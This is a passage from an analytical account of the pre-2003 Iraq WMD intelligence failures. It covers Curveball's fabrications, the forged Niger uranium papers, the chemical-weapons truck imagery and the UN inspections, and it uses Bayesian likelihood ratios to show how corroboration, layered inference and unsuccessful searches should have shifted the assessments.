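Such corroboration could have been very valuable. If each of the three sources had only an even chance of being truthful, each report would have a ratio of 2, and three independent reports would have a combined ratio of 8. That is more than the 5 that Curveball's hundred reports can supply at an r of 0.8. Combined with Curveball's reports, the three would take an analyst from even odds to 40 to 1, or 98 per cent. Without the known fabricator, whose report has a ratio of 1, the odds fall to 20 to 1.

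Even that figure is too high if the other sources had a common reason to tell the same story. United Nations inspectors had found Iraqi military documents that discussed mobile fermentation, and mentioned the idea in their final report in January 1999. An exile who had heard about it could describe mobile plants without having seen one, and anyone seeking asylum or the fall of Saddam had a motive to do so. After the war the CIA found no evidence that the Iraqi National Congress, or anybody else, had coached Curveball, but the sources may not have been independent even without coaching.

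### The warnings and the wall

The first doubts about Curveball arose within months. In May 2000 an American defence official working with the CIA's operations branch met him to check for signs that he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. The result was inconclusive. But Curveball seemed to have a bad hangover, and he spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. Early in 2001 the BND reported that he was "out of control" and that it could not find him.

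None of this shows that he was lying. Someone who drinks and quarrels with his handlers may still have seen a weapons plant, and the WMD Commission accepted that the early signs had more to do with instability than with dishonesty. A more pointed warning came in April 2002, when another foreign service that received his reporting told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of it, but that some of his behaviour was typical of people it would "normally assess as fabricators". The service also listed inconsistencies in his story, but officially continued to support him.

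Curveball had described trailers driving in and out of a site at Djerf al-Naddaf, but in 2001 two foreign intelligence services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the route. CIA analysts set this aside because they could not reconcile it with the rest of his account, which seemed plausible. They also suggested the wall might be a temporary structure Iraq had put up to deceive satellite surveillance.

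An honest source can get a building wrong. If an honest source has a 5 per cent chance of making such an error and a fabricator has a 50 per cent chance, an analyst who had put r, the probability that Curveball was honest, at 0.8 should lower it to 0.29 after finding the error. The likelihood ratio for everything Curveball had said about the plants then drops from 5 to 1.4, which takes an analyst from even odds only to 58 per cent.

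An analyst who started at 80 per cent because of Iraq's history would still be at 85 per cent after this correction. That might have been defensible in 2001, but it would have rested mostly on Iraq's past, and an official reading the assessment would have needed to know that the eyewitness added very little.

### The argument of December 2002

As the NIE was going to press, the CIA again asked the Germans for access to Curveball. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the agency's European operations, says a BND representative told him over lunch that Curveball had had a breakdown and might be a fabricator, that meeting him would be a waste of time, and that the BND would deny this if asked. According to Tenet's memoir, which Prados compares with Drumheller's, the representative later disputed this account and said he had warned only that Curveball was a single source whose information nobody could verify.

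Drumheller passed on the warning but did not think it was very important, because he assumed there was other reporting on the biological programme. He told the commission he could not imagine that Curveball was "it". James Pavitt, the head of CIA operations, did not recall knowing in December 2002 how much depended on Curveball, and his deputy learned it only after the war. Because the estimate appeared to have broad support, the people best placed to question its main source had no reason to think their doubts mattered much.

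On 19 December, an assistant to the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, called a meeting to settle the matter. Margaret Henoch, a manager under Drumheller, argued that nobody had properly checked Curveball and that the agency should not rely on him. She said his reporting had improved suspiciously over time and then dried up once he had secured the right to stay in Germany. A WINPAC analyst argued just as strongly that he was reliable. The assistant regarded the analyst as the "master" of the case and wrote a summary the next day that largely took the analyst's side.

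The summary gave five reasons for believing Curveball:

- His reporting was detailed and technical.
- Other intelligence confirmed that buildings he had described existed.
- United Nations inspectors had found the documents about mobile fermentation.
- American contractors had reproduced his design, and it worked.
- Another émigré had reported that Iraq loaded munitions from a mobile plant.

Most of this evidence would also fit a well-informed liar. Henoch pointed out at the meeting that an engineer who had worked in Baghdad would know the buildings, and she thought he could have taken some of the rest from published material. The documents showed only that Iraq had considered the idea. The contractors' test showed only that such a plant could work, much as a spin test shows only that an aluminium tube can spin. Only the other émigré offered separate evidence of actual weapons work, and he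 seems to have been the asylum seeker who later retracted his story.

The assistant did include a warning that the Germans might be lowering their opinion of Curveball. He later told the commission that, without Curveball, the case for the mobile plants had one other human source "but not much more".

Henoch says she then took her objections to Pavitt, who told her that judging Curveball was the analysts' job. Pavitt did not recall the meeting but agreed it was their job. The DIA's collectors had taken the same position. This left the decision with analysts who could judge whether a mobile plant was technically feasible but had never met Curveball.

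On 20 December the BND again refused access to the source, though it allowed the United States to use his information publicly if the Americans protected him. On 27 January 2003 the CIA's station in Germany warned headquarters that "no one has been able to verify this information" and advised it to think seriously before using the information on so important a subject. Nine days later Powell told the United Nations Security Council that other sources had corroborated an eyewitness account of the plants.

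Who knew what in those last days is still disputed. Drumheller says he told McLaughlin that Curveball might be a fabricator and mentioned the problem to Tenet by telephone the night before the speech. McLaughlin and Tenet both denied it. The WMD Commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard doubts in some form but less sure that he had heard the details, and it found no evidence that anyone told Powell. The cable from Germany is better evidence than anyone's memory, and it was damaging even without an accusation that Curveball was lying, because a source nobody could verify was too little to support high confidence.

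### The recall and the confession

In April and May 2003 American forces in Iraq found two trailers, which the CIA and DIA identified in a published paper as mobile plants for making biological warfare agents. When investigators showed Curveball photographs of the trailers, he picked out components like those he had described. For a while the trailers and his account seemed to confirm each other. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

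Checking his story in Iraq took a few months. The people he had named as designers of the mobile plants did not know who he was. His supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year the secret programme had supposedly started at his office. Relatives said he had been abroad during the fatal accident in 1998, and travel records confirmed it. By the end of October 2003, the WINPAC analysts who had done this work thought his reporting was "all false", but others at the CIA continued to defend it. Senior managers wanted to wait until the search of Iraq was complete and they had spoken to Curveball themselves.

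The CIA got access to Curveball in March 2004. The interviewers asked him about Djerf al-Naddaf, where a six-foot wall would have kept the trailers he described from getting in or out, and he could not explain the discrepancy. In May the CIA formally declared his reporting a fabrication and recalled it.

Al-Janabi eventually admitted that he had lied. Fox News' *Iraqi defector admits lying about WMD to topple Saddam Hussein* reports that he told the Guardian in 2011 that he had had "the chance to fabricate something to topple the regime" and was proud of it. He told the BBC much the same the following year, according to RNZ's *US source admits lying over Iraq's WMDs* (2012). He also told the Guardian that he had backed away from his story when the BND confronted him with his former boss's denials, and that the BND went on taking him seriously, according to DefenceTalk's *Defector admits fabricating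 crucial Iraq WMD intel report*. The CIA had supposed that he lied to get asylum, a less flattering motive than the one he gave, so his confession calls for some caution, as his reports did. The travel records are much stronger evidence because they do not depend on his honesty.

### Uranium from Niger

Several reports can share one mistake even when they don't come from a single witness. The NIE stated that Niger planned to send Iraq several tons of yellowcake, a uranium concentrate. This claim was based mainly on three reports that a foreign intelligence service had given the CIA in late 2001 and early 2002. One contained what it called the "verbatim text" of an agreement, signed in July 2000, for 500 tons.

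The story fitted an earlier report that Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican was arranging a trip to Niger in 1999. That trip was real, so a forged contract would fit it as well as a genuine one. In February 2002 the CIA sent a former American ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to ask his contacts in Niger about the story. A former prime minister told him that he knew of no such contract and would have known of one. The former prime minister also recalled an Iraqi delegation that had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations" in 1999, which he took to mean uranium, but he had let the subject drop because of United Nations sanctions. Wilson's trip therefore produced evidence against a sale and weak evidence that Iraq might have been interested in one.

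On 9 October 2002, days after the NIE, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome papers about the supposed agreement. The State Department's intelligence bureau soon warned the other agencies that it doubted the papers were genuine. WINPAC's analysts did not obtain copies for several months, and in January 2003 they were still citing the uranium story without mentioning the doubts. The IAEA saw that the papers were forgeries as soon as it received them. They contained misspellings, false signatures and wrong official titles, and one gave the date "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", although that day was a Friday.

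The CIA then concluded that the original reports were based on the same forged documents, and in April it recalled all three. Together they had never been stronger evidence than a single report, and they had no value as evidence once the forgery was discovered.

President Bush had by then used the claim in his State of the Union address, attributing it to the British government. Britain was to some extent a second source. Lord Butler's inquiry found that it had other intelligence about the 1999 visit, had not seen the forged papers when it made its judgement, and had claimed only that Iraq sought uranium. Butler thought that claim well founded, partly because uranium made up nearly three quarters of Niger's exports. The CIA was less convinced, and in June 2003 it told Tenet that, without the forged documents, it no longer had enough reporting to conclude that Iraq had pursued uranium abroad.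 The Iraqis told the IAEA that the ambassador had made the visit to deliver an invitation to Niger's president.

### When governments agreed

After the war, defenders of the agencies pointed out that other countries' intelligence services had made the same mistake. According to the *Report of the Inquiry into Australian Intelligence Agencies* (Flood, 2004), the only government that denied Iraq had chemical or biological weapons or was working on them was Saddam's own. This agreement would be strong evidence if each government had its own sources. Five governments with five independent witnesses, each truthful with a probability of 0.8, would have a combined ratio of 3,125, but if all five rely on Curveball, the ratio is only 5.

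Several foreign services relied on Curveball for their views on Iraq's biological weapons. All the services at a 2001 meeting judged the core of his reporting reliable, and the CIA's summary of December 2002 cited their opinion in his favour. One of them had recently confirmed its view but would not say what other sources it had, if any. These endorsements might have reassured the CIA that its analysts had understood the reports correctly, but they could not show that Curveball had told the truth unless somebody had tested his story separately.

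Britain received Curveball's reports through the same German channel. The Iraq Inquiry confirms that all the British assessments of biological weapons production depended on intelligence about mobile facilities. Until March 2002 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which approves the country's main assessments, kept noting that this intelligence was uncorroborated. In September an established British source passed on a new informant's account of mobile fermentation systems for the Iraqi army, which were said to make a protein supplement for food and animal feed. The informant suspected this was untrue but did not connect the systems with germ weapons. The government nevertheless treated his account as corroboration in its public dossier that month.

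After the war, Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) was able to talk to Curveball and found that the reports it had received contained an important technical error. The plants he described would have produced a wet slurry, which does not keep as long as a dried agent and is unsuitable for stockpiling. Lord Butler, quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, concluded that correct reporting would not have supported the judgement that Iraq had recently made stocks of biological agent. Relying on one source through a foreign service had thus added an error unrelated to Curveball's honesty.

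SIS received the report from one of the false corroborators, the fabricator linked to the Iraqi National Congress, but did not issue it, so it never entered British assessments. The Iraq Inquiry's chapter *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003* covers three other important streams of reporting that SIS did issue and then withdrew in 2003 and 2004. One came from a new source, whom SIS was still evaluating, who reported in September 2002 that Iraq was speeding up production of chemical and biological agents. The report reassured the drafters of the dossier, but SIS kept it from the defence specialists best able to judge it. When SIS later interviewed the supposed original informant, he denied having said it.

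The Foreign Office minister Symons (2004) also acknowledged to Parliament that Butler had found the validity of the reporting behind the best-known British claim, that Iraq could deploy some of these weapons within 45 minutes, to be in question. Butler's inquiry thought that long chains of informants were one reason for so many failures. Even a trusted agent could only pass on what somebody else had told him about subjects outside his own knowledge. Two of the main British sources did survive the checks after the war, and Butler noted that their reports had been less worrying than the others. A reader who paid most attention to the alarming reports would therefore have relied disproportionately on the unreliable ones.

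British analysts were more careful about nuclear weapons. They never concluded that the aluminium tubes were for centrifuges. The dossier said there was no definitive intelligence linking the tubes to a nuclear programme, but it left out the committee's warning that Iraq would have had to modify them substantially.

Australia depended almost entirely on intelligence collected by other countries, so its analysts found it hard to question the sources, whom the reports usually described in a few stock phrases. Yet Flood found the analysts more cautious than their American or British colleagues about several claims, including the Niger uranium, the mobile plants and the use of drones to spread chemical or biological agents. They also treated material from Iraqi opposition groups sceptically, and most of it came clearly labelled. They had seen less of the intelligence than the Americans and British,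 and on the whole their assessments were closer to the truth.

The two Australian agencies that assessed this intelligence disagreed. By late January 2003 the Office of National Assessments, which advises the prime minister, had concluded that Iraq must have such weapons. It relied on a growing amount of intelligence and on United Nations inspectors' reports that Iraq was being deceptive. The Defence Intelligence Organisation had the same information but thought the question was still open. It told a parliamentary committee that it had produced 189 reports between September 2002 and March 2003, according to the Australian Parliament's *The Assessments of the Australian Intelligence Community*.

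That committee dated the change in the Office of National Assessments' views to September 2002. The Strategist's *Iraq lessons learned* quotes the committee's suspicion that the office might have been responding, at least unconsciously, to "policy running strong". Flood found no sign of political influence. He criticised both agencies for not challenging their assumptions and sources enough, but doubted that better methods would have changed the basic judgement that Iraq had weapons. He thought they might, at best, have produced a more qualified judgement and a fuller account of the less likely possibilities.

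## The chemical weapons trucks: more photographs mistaken for more activity

The claim that Iraq was making chemical weapons again came mainly from American satellite photographs of trucks at ammunition depots, and did not depend on an informant like Curveball. Nobody disputes that the trucks were there. The analysts misjudged what the trucks were doing, and may also have been wrong to think that truck traffic had increased.

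Through 2001, the agencies believed that Iraq had kept some old chemical munitions and could resume production within weeks, but they continued to report no evidence of large-scale production, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*. The 2002 NIE stated that Iraq had resumed making mustard gas and the nerve agents sarin, cyclosarin and VX. Analysts told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that this judgement rested largely on signs that Iraq had been moving munitions that spring and summer. They had named those four agents because Iraq had made them in the past and, they thought, still could.

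### From a water truck to a weapons programme

The most important vehicle was the "Samarra-type" truck, a modified Mitsubishi water tanker. These tankers escorted shipments from Iraq's chemical weapons complex near Samarra in the 1980s, and in 1991 United Nations inspectors confirmed that Iraq had used them for decontamination (washing away leaked agent). It was also reasonable to look for chemical weapons at ordinary depots, because Iraq had sent them there by truck before 1991, according to UNMOVIC (2004), the United Nations body that inspected Iraq just before the war.

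From March 2002, analysts saw trucks carrying material in and out of depots. At about 11 sites, they noticed signs that some of the cargo might be chemical, including Samarra-type tankers, unusual guards and freshly levelled soil. At al Musayyib, a Republican Guard barracks, a tanker stood at a small fenced store while cargo trucks came and went. Someone later levelled the ground around the store, which might have hidden traces of a spill. Iraqi officials had stalled inspectors at the same barracks in 1997.

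The WMD Commission reconstructed the reasoning that led from these pictures to the NIE:

1. Samarra-type trucks were at suspect depots.
2. The trucks meant that the depots were handling chemical weapons.
3. There were so many of these shipments that Iraq must already have issued chemical weapons to its forces.
4. To have issued so many, Iraq must have restarted production within the past year.

Only the first of these is an observation. The second is the weakest, because Iraq also used the tankers as ordinary water trucks. A State Department analyst told Senate staff that conventional munitions carry some of the same hazards as chemical ones, "so you need a fire safety truck". Grading the soil is also a common fire precaution at ammunition depots. A depot that was careful about fire would therefore have both a tanker and graded soil, so the soil added little to the evidence from the tanker.

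Iraq was also moving many conventional weapons, and the agencies themselves thought these made up most of the munitions traffic in those months. As an invented example, suppose that 10 of every 100 shipments were chemical and that a tanker was present at all 10, but also at 30 of the 90 conventional shipments as a fire precaution. An analyst who treated a tanker as the sign of a chemical shipment would identify all 10 but would be wrong about 30 of the 40 shipments with tankers. Analysts therefore needed some estimate of how often tankers were present at conventional shipments before they could draw any conclusion from seeing one.

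### How uncertainty builds up

Each step in the argument might have seemed fairly safe by itself. Suppose an analyst thought it 80 per cent likely that the trucks meant chemical weapons, 80 per cent likely that, if so, Iraq had issued them to its forces, and 80 per cent likely that, if it had, the weapons were newly made. The probability that all three inferences are right is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51

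so the whole argument is little better than a coin toss. At 95 per cent a step it would still reach only 86 per cent. If the first step is worth 25 per cent, as in the example of the fire trucks, the result is 16 per cent.

The probability that Iraq had restarted production is a little higher than 51 per cent, since it could have done so without any of these trucks being involved. If an analyst gives that a 10 per cent chance when the argument fails, the total rises to 56 per cent. An analyst who ends up at 90 per cent or more must either be nearly certain of every step or have already believed, for reasons unrelated to the photographs, that Iraq had restarted production.

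The WMD Commission called this kind of reasoning "layering". Analysts build one judgement on another without carrying forward the uncertainty of the first, which "results in a false impression of certainty". Layering also makes a single piece of evidence look like several. The NIE's claims that Iraq was producing chemical weapons and that it had added much of its stock in the past year depended on the same trucks, though they sound like separate findings that support each other. If the tankers were there to put out fires, both claims lost their main support.

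### More photographs of more depots

The argument that the production was new depended on the timing of the shipments, which seemed to begin in March 2002. But that same month, American satellites began to cover Baghdad and suspected weapons sites more widely. Until 2000, satellite photography of Iraq had mostly supported the aircraft patrolling the no-fly zones. A study that year recommended paying more attention to Iraq's weapons, and photography of suspected weapons targets more than doubled in 2001 and 2002.

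Not all the analysts knew about this. Some of the depots, including al Musayyib, had not been photographed regularly before, because nobody had linked them with chemical or biological weapons. Analysts therefore had no record of normal activity there to compare with the new pictures.

To see how this can mislead, suppose that Iraq behaves exactly the same way in both years, but that in the second the satellites take more pictures and start photographing depots they had not covered before.

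| Depots | Photographs, year 1 | With a tanker, year 1 | Photographs, year 2 | With a tanker, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered in both years | 100 | 10 | 150 | 15 |
| Covered only in year 2 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| All | 100 | 10 | 250 | 35 |

Tanker sightings rise from 10 to 35, which looks like a surge. An analyst who divides by the number of photographs still finds an increase, from 10 per cent to 14 per cent, because the newly covered depots are busier. The error disappears only when the analyst compares the same depots in both years, since these show a tanker in 10 per cent of the photographs each time. The other depots may always have been busy, and no number of photographs from the second year can show whether they were.

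The WMD Commission said that the apparent increase in activity "may have been due, at least in part," to the extra photography, and that it could not rule out an effect on the judgement about new stocks. CIA chemical weapons analysts replied that they had seen activity fall in late 2002 while the volume of photography was still growing, so the number of sightings was not simply following the number of pictures. This suggests that Iraqi activity really varied, but without an earlier record of the depot it doesn't show that the spring was unusually busy, since traffic might have been normal in the spring and slow in the autumn.

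Analysts also disagreed about whether they could have known that collection had increased. One who had worked on the study of collection told Senate staff that constant feedback let analysts judge whether they were seeing more activity or just more collection. Two others in the CIA's Near East office had not noticed any increase in collection, so the feedback evidently did not reach everyone who needed it.

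Even a real increase in activity would have been poor evidence of chemical weapons, because Iraq was expecting an American attack and had good reason to move conventional ammunition. The agencies believed Iraq had dispersed military units after 11 September 2001 for the same reason, and the CIA found no evidence that the munitions being moved then were chemical. In September 2002 the DIA wrote that it had "no reliable information" on whether Iraq was producing or stockpiling chemical weapons, yet in the same paper it interpreted the unusual munitions traffic as a sign that Iraq was distributing chemical weapons in preparation for war.

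### What was at the depots

After the invasion, the satellite imagery agency looked again at its pictures of al Musayyib, this time with the help of site inspections and interviews with former commanders. It concluded that the pictures showed ordinary maintenance and supply work. Powell had referred to these pictures in his speech to the United Nations.

The Iraq Survey Group reached the same conclusion about al Musayyib in the chemical volume of its *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004). It also recovered two Samarra-type vehicles near Miqdadiyah, another of the 11 depots, and found no sign that anyone had used them for decontamination. The group's list of what analysts had seen at each depot includes one such vehicle alongside trucks moving munitions at Miqdadiyah in 1994 and another at Najaf in 1996. If the group was right that Iraq had destroyed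 its hidden stockpile in 1991, these tankers had been appearing at depots for years without a chemical weapons programme to explain them.

The searchers in effect tested whether the tankers pointed to chemical weapons. From 104 ammunition sites around Baghdad, they picked 26, partly because Samarra-type trucks had appeared near them. Most were empty, wrecked or of no interest, and the eight they visited held no chemical weapons. But looters had stripped many depots, and the group estimated that it had reviewed at most about a tenth of Iraq's munitions, so it could not rule out a few caches of old shells.

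A programme that had made hundreds of tons of agent in a year would have been harder to miss, because it would have needed factories, ingredients and staff. The group found no plant set up to make chemical agents. It interviewed 30 of about 60 leading chemical weapons scientists, and all 30 denied having worked on such weapons since 1990. They had an obvious motive to deny it, but the group's failure to find factories did not depend on their honesty. The group thought Iraq could have produced mustard gas in quantity within three to six months, but in mid-2002 a CIA analyst had told senior officials that Iraq could restart production in days.

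### How 100 tons became the minimum

The NIE's stockpile figure, at least 100 and possibly 500 metric tons, was an inference. No source had reported a stockpile of that size. The agencies had estimated between 10 and 100 tons in 1999 and 100 tons or less in December 2000, so the NIE's minimum was their previous maximum. They raised the estimate mainly because of the trucks. Analysts reasoned that if Iraq was moving chemical weapons around, it must have made more.

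The upper figure was roughly what Iraq had held at the time of the 1991 war, and also took account of how much Iraq could deliver. A State Department analyst told Senate staff that the agencies had calculated it "very poorly". He had not dissented, because 100 tons was a long-standing estimate and "up to" 500 seemed plausible. A footnote in the NIE explained the calculation, but the summary did not mention it. In November 2002 the agencies wrote that they had "almost no information on the size, composition, or location" of the stockpile. Two months later they repeated the range of 100 to 500 tons.

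The older estimates relied on gaps in Iraq's accounts. Iraq could not document what had happened to 550 artillery shells filled with mustard gas or more than 1,500 tons of precursors, the ingredients for chemical agents. In 1998 inspectors also found an Iraqi air force document suggesting that Iraq had used fewer chemical munitions against Iran than it had claimed, which implied that more were left over.

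Either hidden weapons or hurried, secret destruction would explain such gaps. Mahmud Bilal, the scientist who directed the destruction in 1991, told the Iraq Survey Group that he had orders to destroy all the hidden chemical and biological munitions within 48 hours. Everyone forgot about ten tons of an ingredient for mustard gas until a month after the rest was gone. The group admitted that it relied heavily on Bilal's word, though United Nations inspectors had confirmed parts of his account. It never determined what happened to the 550 shells, because senior Iraqis contradicted each other.

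The NIE also judged that Iraq was expanding its chemical industry "primarily" to support weapons production. One argument was that Iraq already had enough chlorine for treating water, so a rebuilt chlorine plant must have had another purpose. The Iraq Survey Group later found that the country had been short of chlorine and that many of its chemical plants were running at less than half capacity. Analysts told Senate staff that "primarily" had never represented their views. The DIA had proposed deleting the word, but did not think the disagreement important enough for a footnote.

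### The informants and the intercepts

The agencies also had other reporting on chemical weapons. One analyst counted between 30 and 40 human sources who had mentioned them. But of the reports alleging that large-scale production had resumed, the agencies rated none as highly reliable and only six as moderately reliable.

One source was an Iraqi chemist who said that Iraq had made a combined nuclear, biological and chemical weapon. Analysts knew this was absurd, since a nuclear explosion would destroy the chemical and biological agents. They also doubted his claim that mobile laboratories had produced tons of VX. Yet they accepted his report that Iraq had learned to stabilise VX so that it could be stored. An analyst who reviewed his reporting after the war said that "half seems credible and half seems preposterous". Discarding the preposterous half does not make the rest reliable, and analysts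 who keep only the claims they find plausible will be left with reports that match what they already believe. The CIA later learned that the chemist had already told his story to two other intelligence services, one of which did not believe anything he said about events after 1991. The CIA eventually recalled all his reports.

Another report said that a factory making castor oil could be used to produce sarin. Castor beans contain ricin, a poison unrelated to sarin. Analysts knew this, but they took the report to mean that the factory could make both poisons, rather than trusting the report less. They had corrected it to fit what they already believed, although a source may get a technical detail wrong and still be right about the main point.

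A third source reported in July 2002 that Iraq had been making chemical agents as of 1998. He also supplied information on missiles, nuclear weapons and biological weapons. This range should have aroused suspicion, because Iraq kept these programmes strictly apart. Analysts in each field saw only the reports on their own subject, so none of them noticed how many programmes he claimed to know about.

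Honest and well-placed informants could have been wrong too. Before the war there were reports that Iraq would use chemical weapons if American troops crossed a "red line" around Baghdad. The Iraq Survey Group's *Chemical Warfare and the Defense of Baghdad* concludes that the line existed but was part of a simple conventional defence. Some Iraqi generals and senior defence officials nevertheless believed there was a plan to use chemical weapons, although they knew nothing about it themselves. Any of them could have confirmed the plan to an American agent in good faith.

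The agencies cited more than two dozen reports from intercepted communications as evidence that Iraq was trying to rebuild its chemical programme. When they reviewed these reports after the war, they found usable information in only a handful. The WMD Commission could not tell why the first count had been so much higher.

Some chemical weapons analysts had doubted that Iraq had large stocks. Reporting on mobile germ plants helped to persuade them, and one CIA analyst told the commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons "was built on the BW [biological weapons] confidence". It makes sense to think that a government hiding one forbidden programme is more likely to be hiding another. But nearly all of the reporting on the plants came from Curveball, so the chemical judgement also relied on his story.

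## The searches that found nothing, and why they did not change the assessment

United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002, eight weeks after the agency heads approved the NIE. They could enter depots and factories that analysts had judged from photographs and second-hand reports. By the time they left in March 2003, they had found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons and no evidence of a nuclear programme. American and British intelligence agencies did not revise their estimates. They distrusted searches that found nothing because they had underestimated Iraq before.

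### The surprise of 1991

In November 1990, shortly before the Gulf War, US agencies had detected no coordinated Iraqi nuclear weapons programme and judged that Iraq would probably not have a bomb until the late 1990s. After the war they learned that Iraq had been pursuing several methods of enriching uranium and had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone had expected. The WMD Commission, in *Case Study*, called this discovery humbling and thought it strongly influenced later assessments. The National Intelligence Council later observed that analysts in 2002 feared "a surprise similar to the one in 1991".

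The analysts had learned that Iraq could hide a large programme from satellites, intercepts and informants, but this did not mean it could hide one from inspectors with the right to go anywhere. Hans Blix (2003), in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, recalled that several inspections in 1991, guided by a government's intelligence, had helped expose important parts of the nuclear programme. Blix, a Swedish diplomat, had headed the IAEA at the time and now led UNMOVIC.

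A second shock came in 1995, when Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's military industries, defected. In 1991 he had organised the hiding of nuclear documents and then, on Saddam's orders, the destruction of undeclared weapons. After he left, Iraq released many papers it had concealed for years. United Nations inspectors also uncovered Iraq's biological weapons programme that year, despite Iraqi denials.

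The disclosures proved that Iraq had been lying until 1995. They were much weaker evidence about what it did afterwards, because a regime would have handed over papers whether it was giving up its last secrets or holding some back. The CIA later concluded that it had misread this episode, in an internal review finished in January 2006 and titled "Misreading Intentions" (*The CIA Iraq 'mea culpa'*, 2012). In passages that Time magazine printed, the reviewers judged that Iraq had changed course because it feared what Kamil would reveal. They found that its "clumsy but genuine" moves towards openness had gone undetected, and had even seemed to confirm that it could and would hide evidence.

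Inspections ended in 1998, after Iraq stopped cooperating. From then on the CIA had no sources of its own in Iraq reporting on the weapons programmes, and a senior policymaker told the WMD Commission that the agencies were "running on fumes". In 1999 a committee of nuclear specialists noted that it still had no specific evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, but that Iraq now had more opportunity to do so. Carnegie Endowment (2004) suggested that the agencies had failed to allow for the decay of Iraq's old weapons and had wrongly assumed that its capabilities would keep growing. With so little new information, the assessments of the 1990s became a baseline that few people questioned.

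### Sixteen weeks of inspections

UNMOVIC looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA, now under Mohamed ElBaradei, looked for a nuclear programme. According to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and the IAEA 237 at 148. Eighty-eight of UNMOVIC's sites and 27 of the IAEA's were new to inspectors.

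The teams arrived without notice. In February Blix told the Security Council that Iraq had almost always let them in promptly, and that he had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance where they were going. The teams had taken more than 300 chemical and biological samples, and the results so far were consistent with Iraq's declarations.

The inspectors found no mobile weapons plants, but they did find some forbidden items. Iraq had declared the Al Samoud 2 missile, which turned out to exceed the permitted range, and the inspectors supervised the destruction of 72 of them. They also found 14 empty rocket warheads designed for chemical weapons, a small quantity of an ingredient for mustard gas, and some spray tanks that Iraq might have modified to spread chemical or biological agents.

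One discovery supported Iraq's account of what had happened to its weapons. Iraq said it had destroyed 157 biological bombs in 1991, and it had apparently buried them. Its excavations in 2003 accounted for 104, and earlier inspectors had dug up 24 at the same site, which left 29 missing. Liquid from two bombs tested positive for anthrax. Finding bombs in the ground is much more likely if Iraq destroyed that batch than if it kept them, but the find cannot establish how much anthrax Iraq had made or whether it had kept any elsewhere.

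The inspectors also checked intelligence tips. One led to a private house containing documents about enriching uranium with lasers. Others led to sites with no forbidden items. Some of these sites held conventional munitions, which showed that Iraq was moving ordinary weapons around the country. Blix questioned the satellite pictures of trucks that Colin Powell had shown the Council nine days earlier. He said that the two images of one depot were taken several weeks apart and that the movement of munitions could just as easily have been routine.

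ElBaradei's reports became firmer over time. On 27 January he said the IAEA had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and, if Iraq kept cooperating, might be able "within the next few months" to give credible assurance that there was none (UN News, *IAEA chief*, 2003). On 7 March he told the Council that three months of intrusive inspections had produced "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revival (United Nations, 2003). He added that industrial capacity at most of the sites had deteriorated substantially.

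Blix was more guarded. An Iraqi document suggested that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for, and he told the Council, "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist," though he did not exclude the possibility. Iraq's long declaration of December 2002 had contained no new evidence on the open questions. In February Iraq supplied the names of 83 people who it said had taken part in destroying chemical weapons in 1991, but the inspectors had little time to question them. They obtained only 14 of the 54 private interviews they asked for. On 7 March Blix said he needed months, not weeks or years, to verify Iraq's disarmament, but the inspectors left eleven days later.

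The Security Council's resolution required Iraq to hand over any remaining weapons or prove that it had destroyed them. The American and British governments pointed out that Iraq had done neither. But this did not show that Iraq still had weapons, because a country that had destroyed them secretly and without keeping records might be unable to prove it. American policy put the burden of proof on Iraq, but the WMD Commission thought the intelligence agencies should have used a more objective standard.

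### What an unsuccessful search is worth

Bayes' rule gives the value of finding nothing. Let d be the probability that a search would find the weapons if they exist. If they do exist, the probability of finding nothing is 1 − d. If they do not exist, the search will certainly find nothing, leaving aside false alarms. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 − d, and

odds after the search = odds before the search × (1 − d)

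An analyst who is 90 per cent sure that Iraq has weapons begins with odds of 9 to 1. If a search finds nothing, and it had a 50 per cent chance of finding weapons that were there, the odds fall to 4.5 to 1, or 82 per cent. If it had a 90 per cent chance, the odds fall to 0.9 to 1, or 47 per cent.

| Chance that the search would find existing weapons (d) | Starting from 90 per cent | Starting from 99 per cent |
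|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 0.1 | 89 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 0.5 | 82 per cent | 98 per cent |
| 0.9 | 47 per cent | 91 per cent |
| 0.99 | 8 per cent | 50 per cent |

The right-hand column shows why the analysts' initial confidence matters. An analyst who starts out 99 per cent sure can conduct a very good search, find nothing, and reasonably still be 91 per cent sure.

The value of d also depends on the weapon. ElBaradei told the Council in February that intrusive inspections could assess whether a country had a nuclear programme even without its full cooperation, according to UN News' *IAEA chief sees no proof of illegal nuclear activity but says probe* (2003). An enrichment plant needs thousands of machines and a large trained staff, so a d of 0.9 does not seem absurd. The agencies had only moderate confidence in their nuclear judgement. With a d of 0.9, an analyst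 who had put its probability at 75 per cent should have lowered it to 23 per cent after the inspections found nothing. A few hundred shells or some vials of bacteria are much easier to hide in a country the size of Iraq. The value of d for these might have been 0.1 or 0.2, and the inspections should hardly have changed anyone's mind.

If analysts expect the other side to deceive the inspectors, they should choose a smaller d. If they think the inspectors had no chance of finding weapons, d is 0, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the search should not change their estimate. But the ratio can never rise above 1, so however cunning Saddam was, the inspectors' failure to find weapons could not make it more likely that he had them.

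Obstruction is separate evidence with its own likelihood ratio. When Iraq blocked inspectors in the 1990s, analysts could reasonably count that as evidence of weapons, because a government with something to hide is more likely to keep inspectors out. But if blocking inspectors makes weapons more probable, letting them in must make weapons less probable, at least slightly. In 2002 the US agencies judged that Iraq had readmitted inspectors partly because it was confident it could hide its weapons. That was possible, and Iraq was also under threat of invasion, so its cooperation may have been only weak evidence against weapons.

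### Disinformation and cover stories

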